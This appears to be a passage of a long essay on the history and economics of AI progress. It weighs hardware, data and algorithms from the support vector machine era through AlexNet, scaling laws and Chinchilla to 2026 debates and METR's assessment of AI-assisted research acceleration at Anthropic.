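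Training a support vector machine has a single best solution, which the program will find, whereas a neural network's result depended on its random starting connection strengths and on settings that took experience to choose. In a 1998 comparison on handwritten digits, LeCun and his colleagues found that neural networks and support vector machines both misread about 1 percent of the digits, although the support vector machine had no built-in knowledge that its inputs were pictures.

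Support vector machines also suited the data and computers of the time. The standard method compares examples in pairs, so 10,000 examples require about 50 million comparisons, which a workstation could manage, but a million examples require about 500 billion. Much of the advantage of support vector machines over neural networks came from the small datasets used to compare them.

By the 2000s the preference had become a prejudice against neural networks. A computer-vision researcher writing in Communications of the ACM recalled a joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title reduced its chance of acceptance at NIPS, which had begun as a meeting about neural networks. He was sceptical himself and told Hinton that vision researchers would believe only results on the real-world datasets they used.

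### Evidence that data had become the constraint

The clearest early evidence about the effect of larger datasets came from a project to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, considered designing better algorithms, but first tried training existing ones on more text. The task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so they could use a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the problem before, without paying anyone to label them.

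They trained four learning methods on increasing amounts of the text and tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount for every tenfold increase in text, and was still rising at a billion words. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2 percent after a million words to 98.8 percent after a billion, cutting errors by two thirds. For "among" and "between", it rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent. Even the simplest method, which looked only at the words immediately before and after the gap, kept improving.

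Combining the votes of three methods was a popular way to get more out of a small dataset. It improved accuracy with the smallest amounts of text but slightly reduced it with the largest. Researchers who compared methods on a million words could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about what would work on a billion. Banko and Brill suggested putting less effort into algorithms and more into collecting text.

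In most tasks, however, the correct answers don't come with the data. When Banko and Brill let their programs label additional text themselves, accuracy improved for a while and then fell. The experiment also needed hardware. The learned models took up more memory as the amount of text grew, and the text alone would have filled several gigabytes. In 1990, the disk drives to store it would have cost a university group tens of thousands of dollars.

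Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, extended the argument to language in general. They doubted that anyone would find formulas for human language as neat as the short ones that often suffice in physics. They took speech recognition and machine translation as examples to follow. Both had succeeded because people produce transcripts and translations in their ordinary work, which gave researchers huge numbers of examples. One lesson was that memorising phrases works well with enough text. All three authors worked at Google, which had more computers and more text than any university. Data and its uses may well have been the more interesting problem for them, but a researcher with one workstation could not have processed their text.

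Computer vision had no equivalent supply of free answers, so people had to label the pictures. Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet in 2007. Most of her colleagues thought the plan was ludicrously large, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Her team took categories from WordNet, a dictionary of concepts, collected candidate pictures from the web and paid people to check them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The team presented the first version in 2009, and the collection eventually held about 15 million pictures in 22,000 categories. One person checking a picture every two seconds, eight hours a day, would need almost three years to get through them all, and the team wanted several people to check each picture. From 2010, an annual contest used 1,000 of the categories.

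### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Hinton's at the University of Toronto, built the network that won the 2012 contest. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, now called AlexNet, which has 650,000 units and 60 million connection strengths. Its first five layers are convolutional, meaning that each unit takes input from a small patch and that units detecting the same pattern in different places share their strengths. The first layer can search a whole picture for 96 patterns with only about 35,000 strengths. The last three layers contain most of the 60 million strengths and turn the results into a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

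Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million labelled pictures, making about 90 passes through the set, on two graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which computer games need to draw scenes and neural networks need to add up weighted inputs. Dan Cireşan and his colleagues had used a GPU to set a record for recognising handwritten digits in 2010. Krizhevsky's two Nvidia GTX 580 cards cost about $500 each, and training took between five and six days.

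The contest allowed five guesses per picture. The Toronto entry missed the right answer in 15.3 percent of pictures and the runner-up in 26.2 percent. The runner-up combined several classifiers that worked from hand-designed descriptions of each picture. The Toronto entry also combined several models. It used seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full collection of 15 million pictures. A single network trained for one week missed 18.2 percent, so the lead was eight points even without the extra computation.

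| Ingredient | Available from | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers trained by backpropagation | 1989 | Removing a middle layer cost about 2 points (one guess) |
| Shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of pictures | 1990s | Made such a large network possible; recolouring alone gained over 1 point (one guess) |
| Units that output max(0, x) | 1969, tested in deep networks from 2009 | Learned six times faster in a small test |
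| GPUs that researchers could easily program | 2007, this model 2010 | Training in under a week; using two instead of one gained 1.2 points (five guesses) |
| ImageNet | 2009, contest data 2010 | 1.2 million labelled examples |
| Dropout | 2012 | Reduced memorisation, but doubled the training needed |
| Scaling down each unit's output when similar units are active | 2012, a close relative 2009 | Gained 1.2 points (five guesses) |

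Dropout switches off a random half of the units in some layers each time the network is trained on a picture, so that no unit comes to depend on particular others. It was the newest important idea in the list, though the former sceptic writing in Communications of the ACM later judged it "not so crucial" once other techniques had appeared. The gains in the table do not add up to the lead over the runner-up, and should not be expected to, because Krizhevsky and his colleagues measured each one by removing a single ingredient and keeping the others. Several of the ingredients would have helped little on their own. Without the altered copies of the pictures, for example, they would have had to use a much smaller network, and the second GPU would have been of little use.

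According to the paper, the main limits on the network's size were the GPUs' memory, 3 gigabytes each, and how long its designers were willing to train it. They expected faster GPUs and larger datasets to improve the results without any new ideas.

Vision researchers were impressed, but some asked whether the network would work on other tasks, such as finding several objects in one picture, and whether other groups could reproduce the result. Within a year or two other groups had reproduced it, and most of the field had changed methods. Speech researchers had been similarly surprised earlier. According to the history in Communications of the ACM, Hinton and two students began a project in 2009 and took a few months to match a Microsoft system that had taken more than a decade to build.

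### Hinton's diagnosis

Accounts disagree about why backpropagation took so long to succeed after 1986. MIT Technology Review credited its eventual success to increasing computing power. In the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues blamed a lack of both labelled data and computation in the prologue, but called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient" in the epilogue. In his 2015 slides, Hinton said that everyone had drawn the wrong conclusions at the time, and he gave four reasons for the delay: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers had chosen the starting connection strengths "in a stupid way", and they had used the wrong type of unit.

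The first two figures are about right. The 1986 network that learned family relationships had 100 facts to learn from. AlexNet had 12,000 times as many examples, and about 160 times as many as Bell Labs' digit dataset. Training AlexNet once took roughly 4.6 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, or about a trillion a second over five and a half days. A 1-MIPS workstation of 1986 could do at most a million a second, so the same training would have taken more than 14,000 years.

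The other two reasons were ideas that needed little computing power. When connection strengths are drawn at random around zero, a layer of n units changes the size of the error signal by a factor of about s√n, where s is the typical size of a strength. A thousand units with strengths of about 0.01 shrink the signal to a third at every layer, and the slope h(1 − h) shrinks it further. Setting s to 1/√n, or about 0.03 in this example, prevents the first kind of shrinkage, and LeCun and three colleagues recommended that rule in 1998. Replacing the old unit with max(0, x) prevents the second, because its slope is exactly 1 whenever it is active. Kunihiko Fukushima had used such units in 1969, but few people thought of them as a cure for slow learning until about 2010.

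The initial weights may have mattered less than Hinton's list suggests. AlexNet used a fixed scale of 0.01 for them in every layer, with no adjustment for n, and gave some units positive initial biases so that they would begin learning.

Hinton's opinion had also changed. From 2006 he and his students promoted a different remedy. They trained each layer in turn to model its input without labels, and used backpropagation only for the final adjustments. In 2009 this gave them a record on a standard speech test, with 23.0 percent of sounds wrong compared with the previous best of 24.4 percent. In a talk from about that time, *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, Hinton presented two systems that learned about 100 million parameters in a few days on GPUs, with far fewer than a million labelled pictures. At the time, it looked as if a better method could solve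 a shortage of labels. AlexNet did not use the layer-by-layer training, and by 2015 Hinton considered that training useful mainly when labels were scarce.

### Would the hardware of 2000 have been enough?

Suppose a laboratory in 2000 had the complete design of AlexNet. A good desktop computer could perform perhaps a billion useful arithmetic operations a second, so one training run would have taken more than 14 years. The fastest supercomputer that year, ASCI White, performed nearly 5 trillion a second on a standard test and could in principle have finished the run in about 26 hours. But it cost $110 million, and the US government had bought it to simulate nuclear weapons.

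A well-funded university department could have afforded a cluster of 100 desktop computers. If the work divided perfectly among them, the calculation would have taken 53 days. The machines would also have had to exchange their corrections to 60 million connection strengths, about 240 megabytes, after every batch of 128 pictures. Sending that much once over an ordinary office network of the time took about 19 seconds, and 90 passes through the pictures make about 840,000 batches. The exchanges would have added at least half a year, unless somebody found a way to send less data. The result would have been possible, but slow and expensive. With the old type of unit, it could have taken several times longer.

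The data were also obtainable. Google's image search covered 250 million pictures when it opened in 2001. Checking 1.2 million pictures by hand, at six seconds each, takes 2,000 hours, or about one person-year. Even if the checkers had to reject several pictures for every one they kept, the labour would have been trivial compared with what Lenat's team put into Cyc.

A laboratory without the design would have been much worse off. Krizhevsky could test a full-sized network every week on $1,000 worth of cards, while the cluster would have allowed one or two attempts a year. He first tried some of his ideas, including the faster units, on much smaller pictures, and a researcher in 2000 could have done the same. So the hardware of 2000 would probably have allowed someone to find the right units and starting strengths, but not to learn by trial and error how to build a network of AlexNet's size.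 Attempting a network that large would have required a funder to pay for the cluster and the labelling based on results with handwritten digits, where support vector machines did about as well.

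## From 2012 to 2026: compute as a planned input

Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two graphics cards that together cost about $1,000. Within a decade AI companies were spending millions of dollars on a single training run, and they chose the amount with formulas that predicted how good the resulting model would be. They could estimate the benefit of a much larger machine before they bought it, whereas earlier researchers could only guess whether one would help.

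### Amodei and Hernandez's count

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found in *AI and compute* (2018) that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. The systems they covered ranged from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. At the pace of Moore's law, which they took to be a doubling every two years, compute would have grown sevenfold. According to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, the post originally assumed a doubling every 18 months, which gives twelvefold growth. Either way, most of the growth must have come from using more chips, running them for longer and designing them for neural networks.

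Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called this growth "astoundingly fast" and asked how long it could last. A doubling every 3.4 months is nearly twelvefold growth per year. Even if the price of computing halves every two years, spending on the largest run must grow about eightfold per year to keep up. At that rate, if the largest run cost $1 million in 2018, the largest in 2023 would cost over $30 billion.

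Later estimates are lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, cites growth of four to five times per year since 2010. Even that rate is far faster than chips improve, so companies had to keep spending more and wanted to know what they would get for the money.

### The scaling laws of 2020

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured how language models improve with more compute and published the results in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average penalty for its predictions, so lower is better. Kaplan's group trained models of very different sizes and found that each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11 percent, across a more than ten-million-fold range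 of compute.

A company could therefore train several small models, draw a line through the results and estimate the loss of a model that needed a hundred times as much compute. It could not use the line to predict which new abilities would come with the lower loss.

The laws also described how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's group recommended a model about five times as large, trained on less than twice as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters (connection strengths) and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens.

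### The Chinchilla correction

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and reached a different answer. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}, \qquad C \approx 6ND$$

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute in FLOPs. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grow. The factor of 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and about four for backpropagation.

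To test the formula, they spent roughly Gopher's compute on a model a quarter of the size, called Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute, 6ND | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

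Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most of the tests DeepMind gave both models, although the difference in loss looks small. A loss of 1.99 is like choosing among 7.3 equally likely tokens each time, and 1.94 is like choosing among 6.9. Chinchilla also took about a quarter as much computation to run. By the same formula, an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937.

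Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule. For a model with N parameters trained on D = 20N tokens, the compute is 6 × N × 20N = 120N². A budget of 5.9 × 10^23 operations gives N = √(5.9 × 10^23 / 120), or about 70 billion parameters, and D = 1.4 trillion tokens. With a hundred times the budget, both would grow tenfold. Under the 2020 rule, the model would grow 29-fold and the training text only 3.5-fold.

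The rule makes the exact split between parameters and tokens look more important than it is. With the rounded constants above, the lowest loss for this budget comes at about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, but that loss is only 0.007 below Chinchilla's. The three methods Hoffmann's group used put the best size between 40 and 70 billion parameters.

Hoffmann and his colleagues blamed the earlier error partly on a training setting. A training program makes smaller adjustments to the parameters as a run goes on, and Kaplan's group had used the same schedule of adjustments for short and long runs, which made extra data look less useful than it was. So from 2020 to 2022 several laboratories spent much of their compute on models that were too large for their data. They misjudged which input they were short of, even though text was still plentiful and they had more precise measurements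 than any earlier AI researchers.

### After Chinchilla

Both laws are now outdated as guides to dividing a whole budget. Cunningham and his colleagues still call Chinchilla the basic model for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But the 20-token rule minimises only the compute used in training. If millions of people will use a model, making it smaller and training it for longer saves compute overall. Meta trained the smallest of its first Llama 3 models, released in 2024 with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

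Companies have also moved much of their effort to post-training, the stage after pretraining. A large part of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, learned this way to reason at length before answering. Companies now have to decide how much compute to use for pretraining, for reinforcement learning and for each answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, so outsiders cannot check how companies make that choice.

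GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model, Epoch AI found in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that continuing this trend with GPT-5 would have required about 10^27 FLOPs of pretraining, or about two billion times AlexNet's training compute.

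Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had been alarmed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from its rival Anthropic. The evidence supports only the conclusion that in 2025 OpenAI expected each additional unit of compute to help more in post-training than in pretraining. Some commentators concluded that scaling was dead, but post-training also uses compute, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the upward trend.

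### Data, memory and power

A shortage of text is one reason not to keep enlarging pretraining runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^27 FLOPs would use about 58 trillion tokens, and a run a hundred times larger would use 580 trillion. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion usable tokens of public text, though the true figure could be three times higher or lower.

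Researchers disagree about whether this will stop progress. Cunningham and his colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which reports that most algorithmic progress stretches the available data further. They also cite Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better-filtered text and the problems that companies buy or build for post-training. Cunningham and his colleagues think filtering gives a one-time boost, while companies may be able to keep producing more post-training data, partly with AI's help. But reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers, and these problems are much easier to produce in mathematics and programming than in most other work.

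Generating attempts also puts a heavy load on memory. To produce one token, a chip has to read all the parameters the model uses. With 70 billion one-byte parameters, an Nvidia H100, which reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, can produce about 48 tokens per second for one user, although its arithmetic circuits could handle around 7,000. Serving many users at once makes better use of the circuits because each reading of the parameters serves everyone, but each user's text also takes up memory. Fast memory chips are therefore a separate constraint from arithmetic speed, and the distinction between speed and memory mattered on the PDP-10 too. In October 2025 SK Hynix, the largest maker of the memory used in AI chips, said that customers had already taken up its production for 2026.

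The chips also need electricity. In an interview in the autumn of 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his problem was now a lack of powered buildings to plug chips into, rather than the supply of chips. Local opposition adds to the delay, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

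The same paper estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training run keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, it will use a larger share of those chips each year, which cannot continue indefinitely. Money could also run out, a possibility that Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors, describes as running out of GDP.

### Compute for experiments

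Most of a laboratory's compute does not go into the models it releases. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Cunningham and his colleagues report that final training runs used about 10 percent of the compute for research and development, with similar ratios for Chinese companies. The other 90 percent includes any training that did not directly produce a public model, so some of it may have gone to large models that OpenAI decided not to release.

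This fits Moravec's 1976 claim that researchers had more ideas than machine time to test them, but it does not prove the claim, since a company with plenty of compute might use 90 percent of it on experiments of little value.

Running AI systems now takes chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

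### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, still treats compute as the first of several inputs that could run short. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic inputs. This is close to Richard Sutton's view in "The Bitter Lesson". Amodei's list begins with raw compute and also includes the quantity and quality of data, the length of training and an objective that can be scaled up.

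Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, thinks the constraint has changed. He told Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to research with big computers. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. In the 1990s, he said, compute was the bottleneck because people with good ideas could give only small demonstrations that convinced nobody. By 2025, he said, there were more AI companies than ideas, and there was enough compute to test most ideas.

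As evidence, Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet had needed only two GPUs, and that no experiment in the original work on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had used more than 64. This shows that important ideas can begin on modest hardware. It is weaker evidence that most of them do, because a method that needed greater scale and performed poorly on 64 GPUs would probably never have become famous. Having only two GPUs also limited AlexNet's size.

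Yann LeCun goes further and thinks large language models are the wrong approach. In September 2026 he was still arguing that they would not lead to human-level intelligence. Like McCarthy's doubt about a billion-fold increase in processing power, this is a claim about what would be enough. Even if LeCun is right, more compute could still be the fastest way to improve the language models that most companies are building. He favours systems that learn to predict how the physical world changes, for example from video. These would also need a great deal of compute, since video contains far more data than text.

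Other researchers focus on how ideas become better models, a process that needs both people and experiments. They mainly ask how far one can replace the other.

### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate whether compute and researchers are substitutes or complements by looking at how AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If the companies bought much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably substitutes, and if they hardly changed the ratio, the inputs are probably complements.

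The baseline model gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and compute well above 1, so extra labour could largely make up for a shortage of compute. The second model accounts for the growing size of experiments and gives a σ of about 0, which implies almost no substitution.

The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries, and a company buys 100 times as much per researcher. The ratio of compute to researchers has risen by the square of the change in relative price, which implies a σ of 2. But if a useful experiment now takes 100 times as much compute, each researcher can run only as many experiments as before. Each experiment costs ten times as much relative to a salary, yet the company has not cut the number per researcher, which implies a σ of 0.

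The two models have very different consequences. With equal weights and equal starting amounts of each input, ten times as much labour raises research effort 4.3-fold at a σ of 2 and not at all at a σ of 0. The choice between the models depends on whether researchers must test their ideas at nearly full size or can learn enough from small runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their figures for compute and wages are limited. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* avoids the problem by leaving bottlenecks in training and experimental compute out of its model, and notes this restriction.

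Giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute would provide better evidence, but it would be expensive. Cunningham's group, which includes Whitfill and Wu, suggests a cheaper method. A company could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute and with both. Historians have to ask nearly the same counterfactual questions about 1970, but the managers could answer before anyone knows what happened next.

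### Can AI research speed itself up?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether better AI could keep accelerating AI research with no growth in compute or human labour. If it could, hardware would no longer be the bottleneck, at least for a while.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. It estimates that gaining one ECI point takes roughly 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. It also assumes that algorithmic efficiency and the research effort behind it have grown at about the same rate, roughly tripling each year. Under these assumptions, progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point makes AI researchers, with all their inputs combined, at least 15 percent more productive.

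To see whether it does, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the earlier model did not show that AI sped up engineers. They set this against the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported by 2026. Spread over 16 points, that gain is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. They think fourfold is probably too high, so the true figure would be even lower. But they also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, and they describe the whole calculation as very rough.

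Progress might also come in spurts. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use one unit of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times more efficient cuts the total from 2 units to 1.1, a 1.8-fold gain, and further improvements to the same step can't raise the gain above twofold.

The paper lists experimental compute, training compute, data and human labour among the inputs that could stop an acceleration. Whitfill and Cunningham had summarised this part in a July note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and employs them both. They found no overwhelming evidence for any one of these bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

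### METR's visit to Anthropic

Other METR researchers then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

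The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's main estimate, based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, is 1.9 times. Other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduces the main estimate to 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

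Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic leader who helped write the 2020 scaling laws, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but found it hard to say by how much.

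METR's finding about compute means only that training compute did not start growing faster. It doesn't show how much of the progress came from compute growing at its old rate. The AI assistance also runs on compute, so Anthropic may have found ideas faster because it had more machines to run that assistance.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the rate of AI progress. Suppose better algorithms and more training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires three from algorithms. If research labour and experimental compute matter equally, and experimental compute grows no faster than before, tripling algorithmic progress takes 3², or nine,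 times as much labour. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times, and she raises the final figure to perhaps ten because the easiest improvements are made first.

Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about twelvefold, in informal polls. This agreement is limited support, since METR considered the polls very weak evidence and Cotra's result depends on a σ of exactly 1. At a σ of ½, with equal weights and equal starting amounts, unlimited labour could at most double research output, so algorithms could not have improved three times as fast. METR's result therefore counts against the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's models, unless Anthropic's experimental compute also began to grow faster or its researchers learned to work with smaller experiments.

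METR saw no sign that training compute, experimental compute, data or a lack of algorithmic improvements would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But its researchers were not confident in this conclusion, and they changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times as they received more detailed information.

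## Experiments that separate hardware from ideas

An experimenter can run a recent method on an old problem or at the speed of an old computer, or run an old method on a recent machine. Other researchers have used records of past performance to estimate how much of the progress came from hardware and how much from better methods.

### New methods on an old problem

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained their digit-reading network on 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, which Sun rated at about 10 MIPS, ten times the speed of Moravec's typical AI computer. The trained network misread 5 percent of the 2,007 test digits.

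Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt the network in 2022. The same training took about 90 seconds on his laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original. He then added newer methods one after another without changing the network's size.

| Version | Test digits misread, out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| Original network | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 82 |
| Adding an error measure meant for choosing among categories | 87 |
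| Adding a 2010s method of adjusting the connections | 72 |
| Adding random shifts of the pictures by one pixel | 43 |
| Adding dropout and max(0, x) units | 32 |
| Karpathy's copy with 50,000 training digits | 54 |
| All the changes with 50,000 training digits | 24 |

With the original amount of data, the new methods removed about 60 percent of the errors, so better ideas would have helped in 1989. They also needed more computation. The final version made 80 passes through the digits instead of 23, which would have taken at least ten days on the Sun workstation. The largest single gain came from shifting the pictures, which requires no modern mathematics but does require longer training.

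Training on more data would have taken even longer. A hundred passes through 50,000 digits would have shown the network 5 million pictures instead of 168,000, which would have taken the Sun about three months. Karpathy soon ran out of changes that helped a network this small. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

The original digits are lost, so Karpathy used scaled-down images from a later collection. Because his reproduction made 20 fewer errors than the original before he had improved anything, small differences in the table mean little.

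Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made a similar comparison for programs that classify photographs. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), they found that the methods of 2019 could match AlexNet's accuracy with 1/44 of the training compute. On a desktop computer from 2000, that would have cut the training time from more than 14 years to about four months, if the program had fit in memory.

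### Modern chess on a 1994 computer

Michael Hippke tried to measure the same kind of gain in chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), he defined an overhang as a situation in which computers are already powerful enough for a task but programs are not yet good enough. He had Stockfish 8, a leading program of 2016, play 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of itself and older programs. He slowed it by limiting how many positions it could search, then worked out which old computers would have searched at that rate.

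Stockfish reached a rating of 2,850, about Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS, close to the roughly 70 MIPS of a 100 MHz 486, a personal computer processor introduced in 1994. Moravec's estimate for Deep Blue was about 44,000 times Stockfish's 68 MIPS. Hippke's figure for the gain from better programs is smaller, between a hundredfold and a thousandfold, or about ten years of hardware progress. He compared Stockfish with the best programs for ordinary computers, which by this measure already used their hardware better than Deep Blue did.

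Hippke put the error in his speed estimates at less than 50 percent, which hardly matters for gains this large. His treatment of memory is a bigger problem. He gave Stockfish a gigabyte to store positions it had already examined. In a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang*, he acknowledged that this much memory was almost unheard of on a 486. A typical 486 had 4 to 16 megabytes. The ratings also come from games between programs, so they may not exactly match the scale for human players.

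In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke put Stockfish's rating at about 3,000 on a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common computer in 1997. Even with a generous allowance for memory, a desktop computer might have beaten Kasparov that year. But the gap between Stockfish and its predecessors narrowed on the slowest machines, such as the 386 computers of the late 1980s. The newer program was better partly because it made good use of faster computers.

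The reverse test, an old program on a new computer, was harder to find. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke searched a large ratings list that included a program from 1997, but that program had been rated on an old computer.

### Running a language model on Windows 98

Hippke noted that creating a neural network takes far more computation than running one. At the end of 2024, for example, the start-up EXO Labs ran small language models on a Windows 98 computer with a 350 MHz Pentium II processor. A model with 260,000 parameters produced about 40 tokens a second and wrote simple children's stories. A model with 15 million parameters produced about one token a second, and one with a billion took nearly two minutes per token.

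Training a language model on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, and the model has to train on a great many tokens. Even if a 1998 computer could run a language model, that would not show that somebody could have built one then.

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, the 15-million-parameter model would need 300 million tokens. Training it would take as much computation as producing 900 million tokens, which would take more than 28 years at one token per second. By the same rule, the smallest model would take four and a half days to train, although developers usually train such small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

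The training text was another obstacle. The two smallest models learned from children's stories that did not exist in 1998, because much larger language models wrote them. The demonstration shows that a 1998 computer could run a small language model that had already been trained elsewhere.

### Old methods on new machines

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tried an old method on new hardware in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They asked whether plain backpropagation really failed in networks with many layers, or only needed more training than anyone had given it. Their networks had no convolutional layers and no layer-by-layer pretraining, and ran on a single Nvidia GTX 280 graphics card.

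The group trained five networks on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, and tested them on another 10,000. The smallest network, with two hidden layers and 1.3 million connection strengths, trained for 23 hours and misread 0.49 percent of the test digits. The best, with five hidden layers and 12.1 million connection strengths, trained for 114.5 hours and misread 0.35 percent. The previous record, set with a more complicated method, was 0.39 percent.

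The new record was better by only four digits in 10,000, which could easily be chance. Even so, such a simple method did at least as well as the complicated ones. The vanishing gradient was a real problem, but longer training largely overcame it in these networks.

The graphics card ran the main calculation about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Without it, the best network would have taken roughly six months to train. Cireşan's group estimated that processors were at least another 20 times slower when researchers first tested such networks on MNIST in the late 1990s. At that speed, training would have taken about ten years.

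Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their experiment supports this for handwritten digits, but it also used some ideas newer than backpropagation. Before every pass, the program rotated, stretched and warped all the training digits, partly to imitate the uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand. Patrice Simard and his colleagues had published the warping method in 2003. It gave the network practically unlimited new examples. Without it, the network, which had 12 million connection strengths, could have memorised the 60,000 originals.

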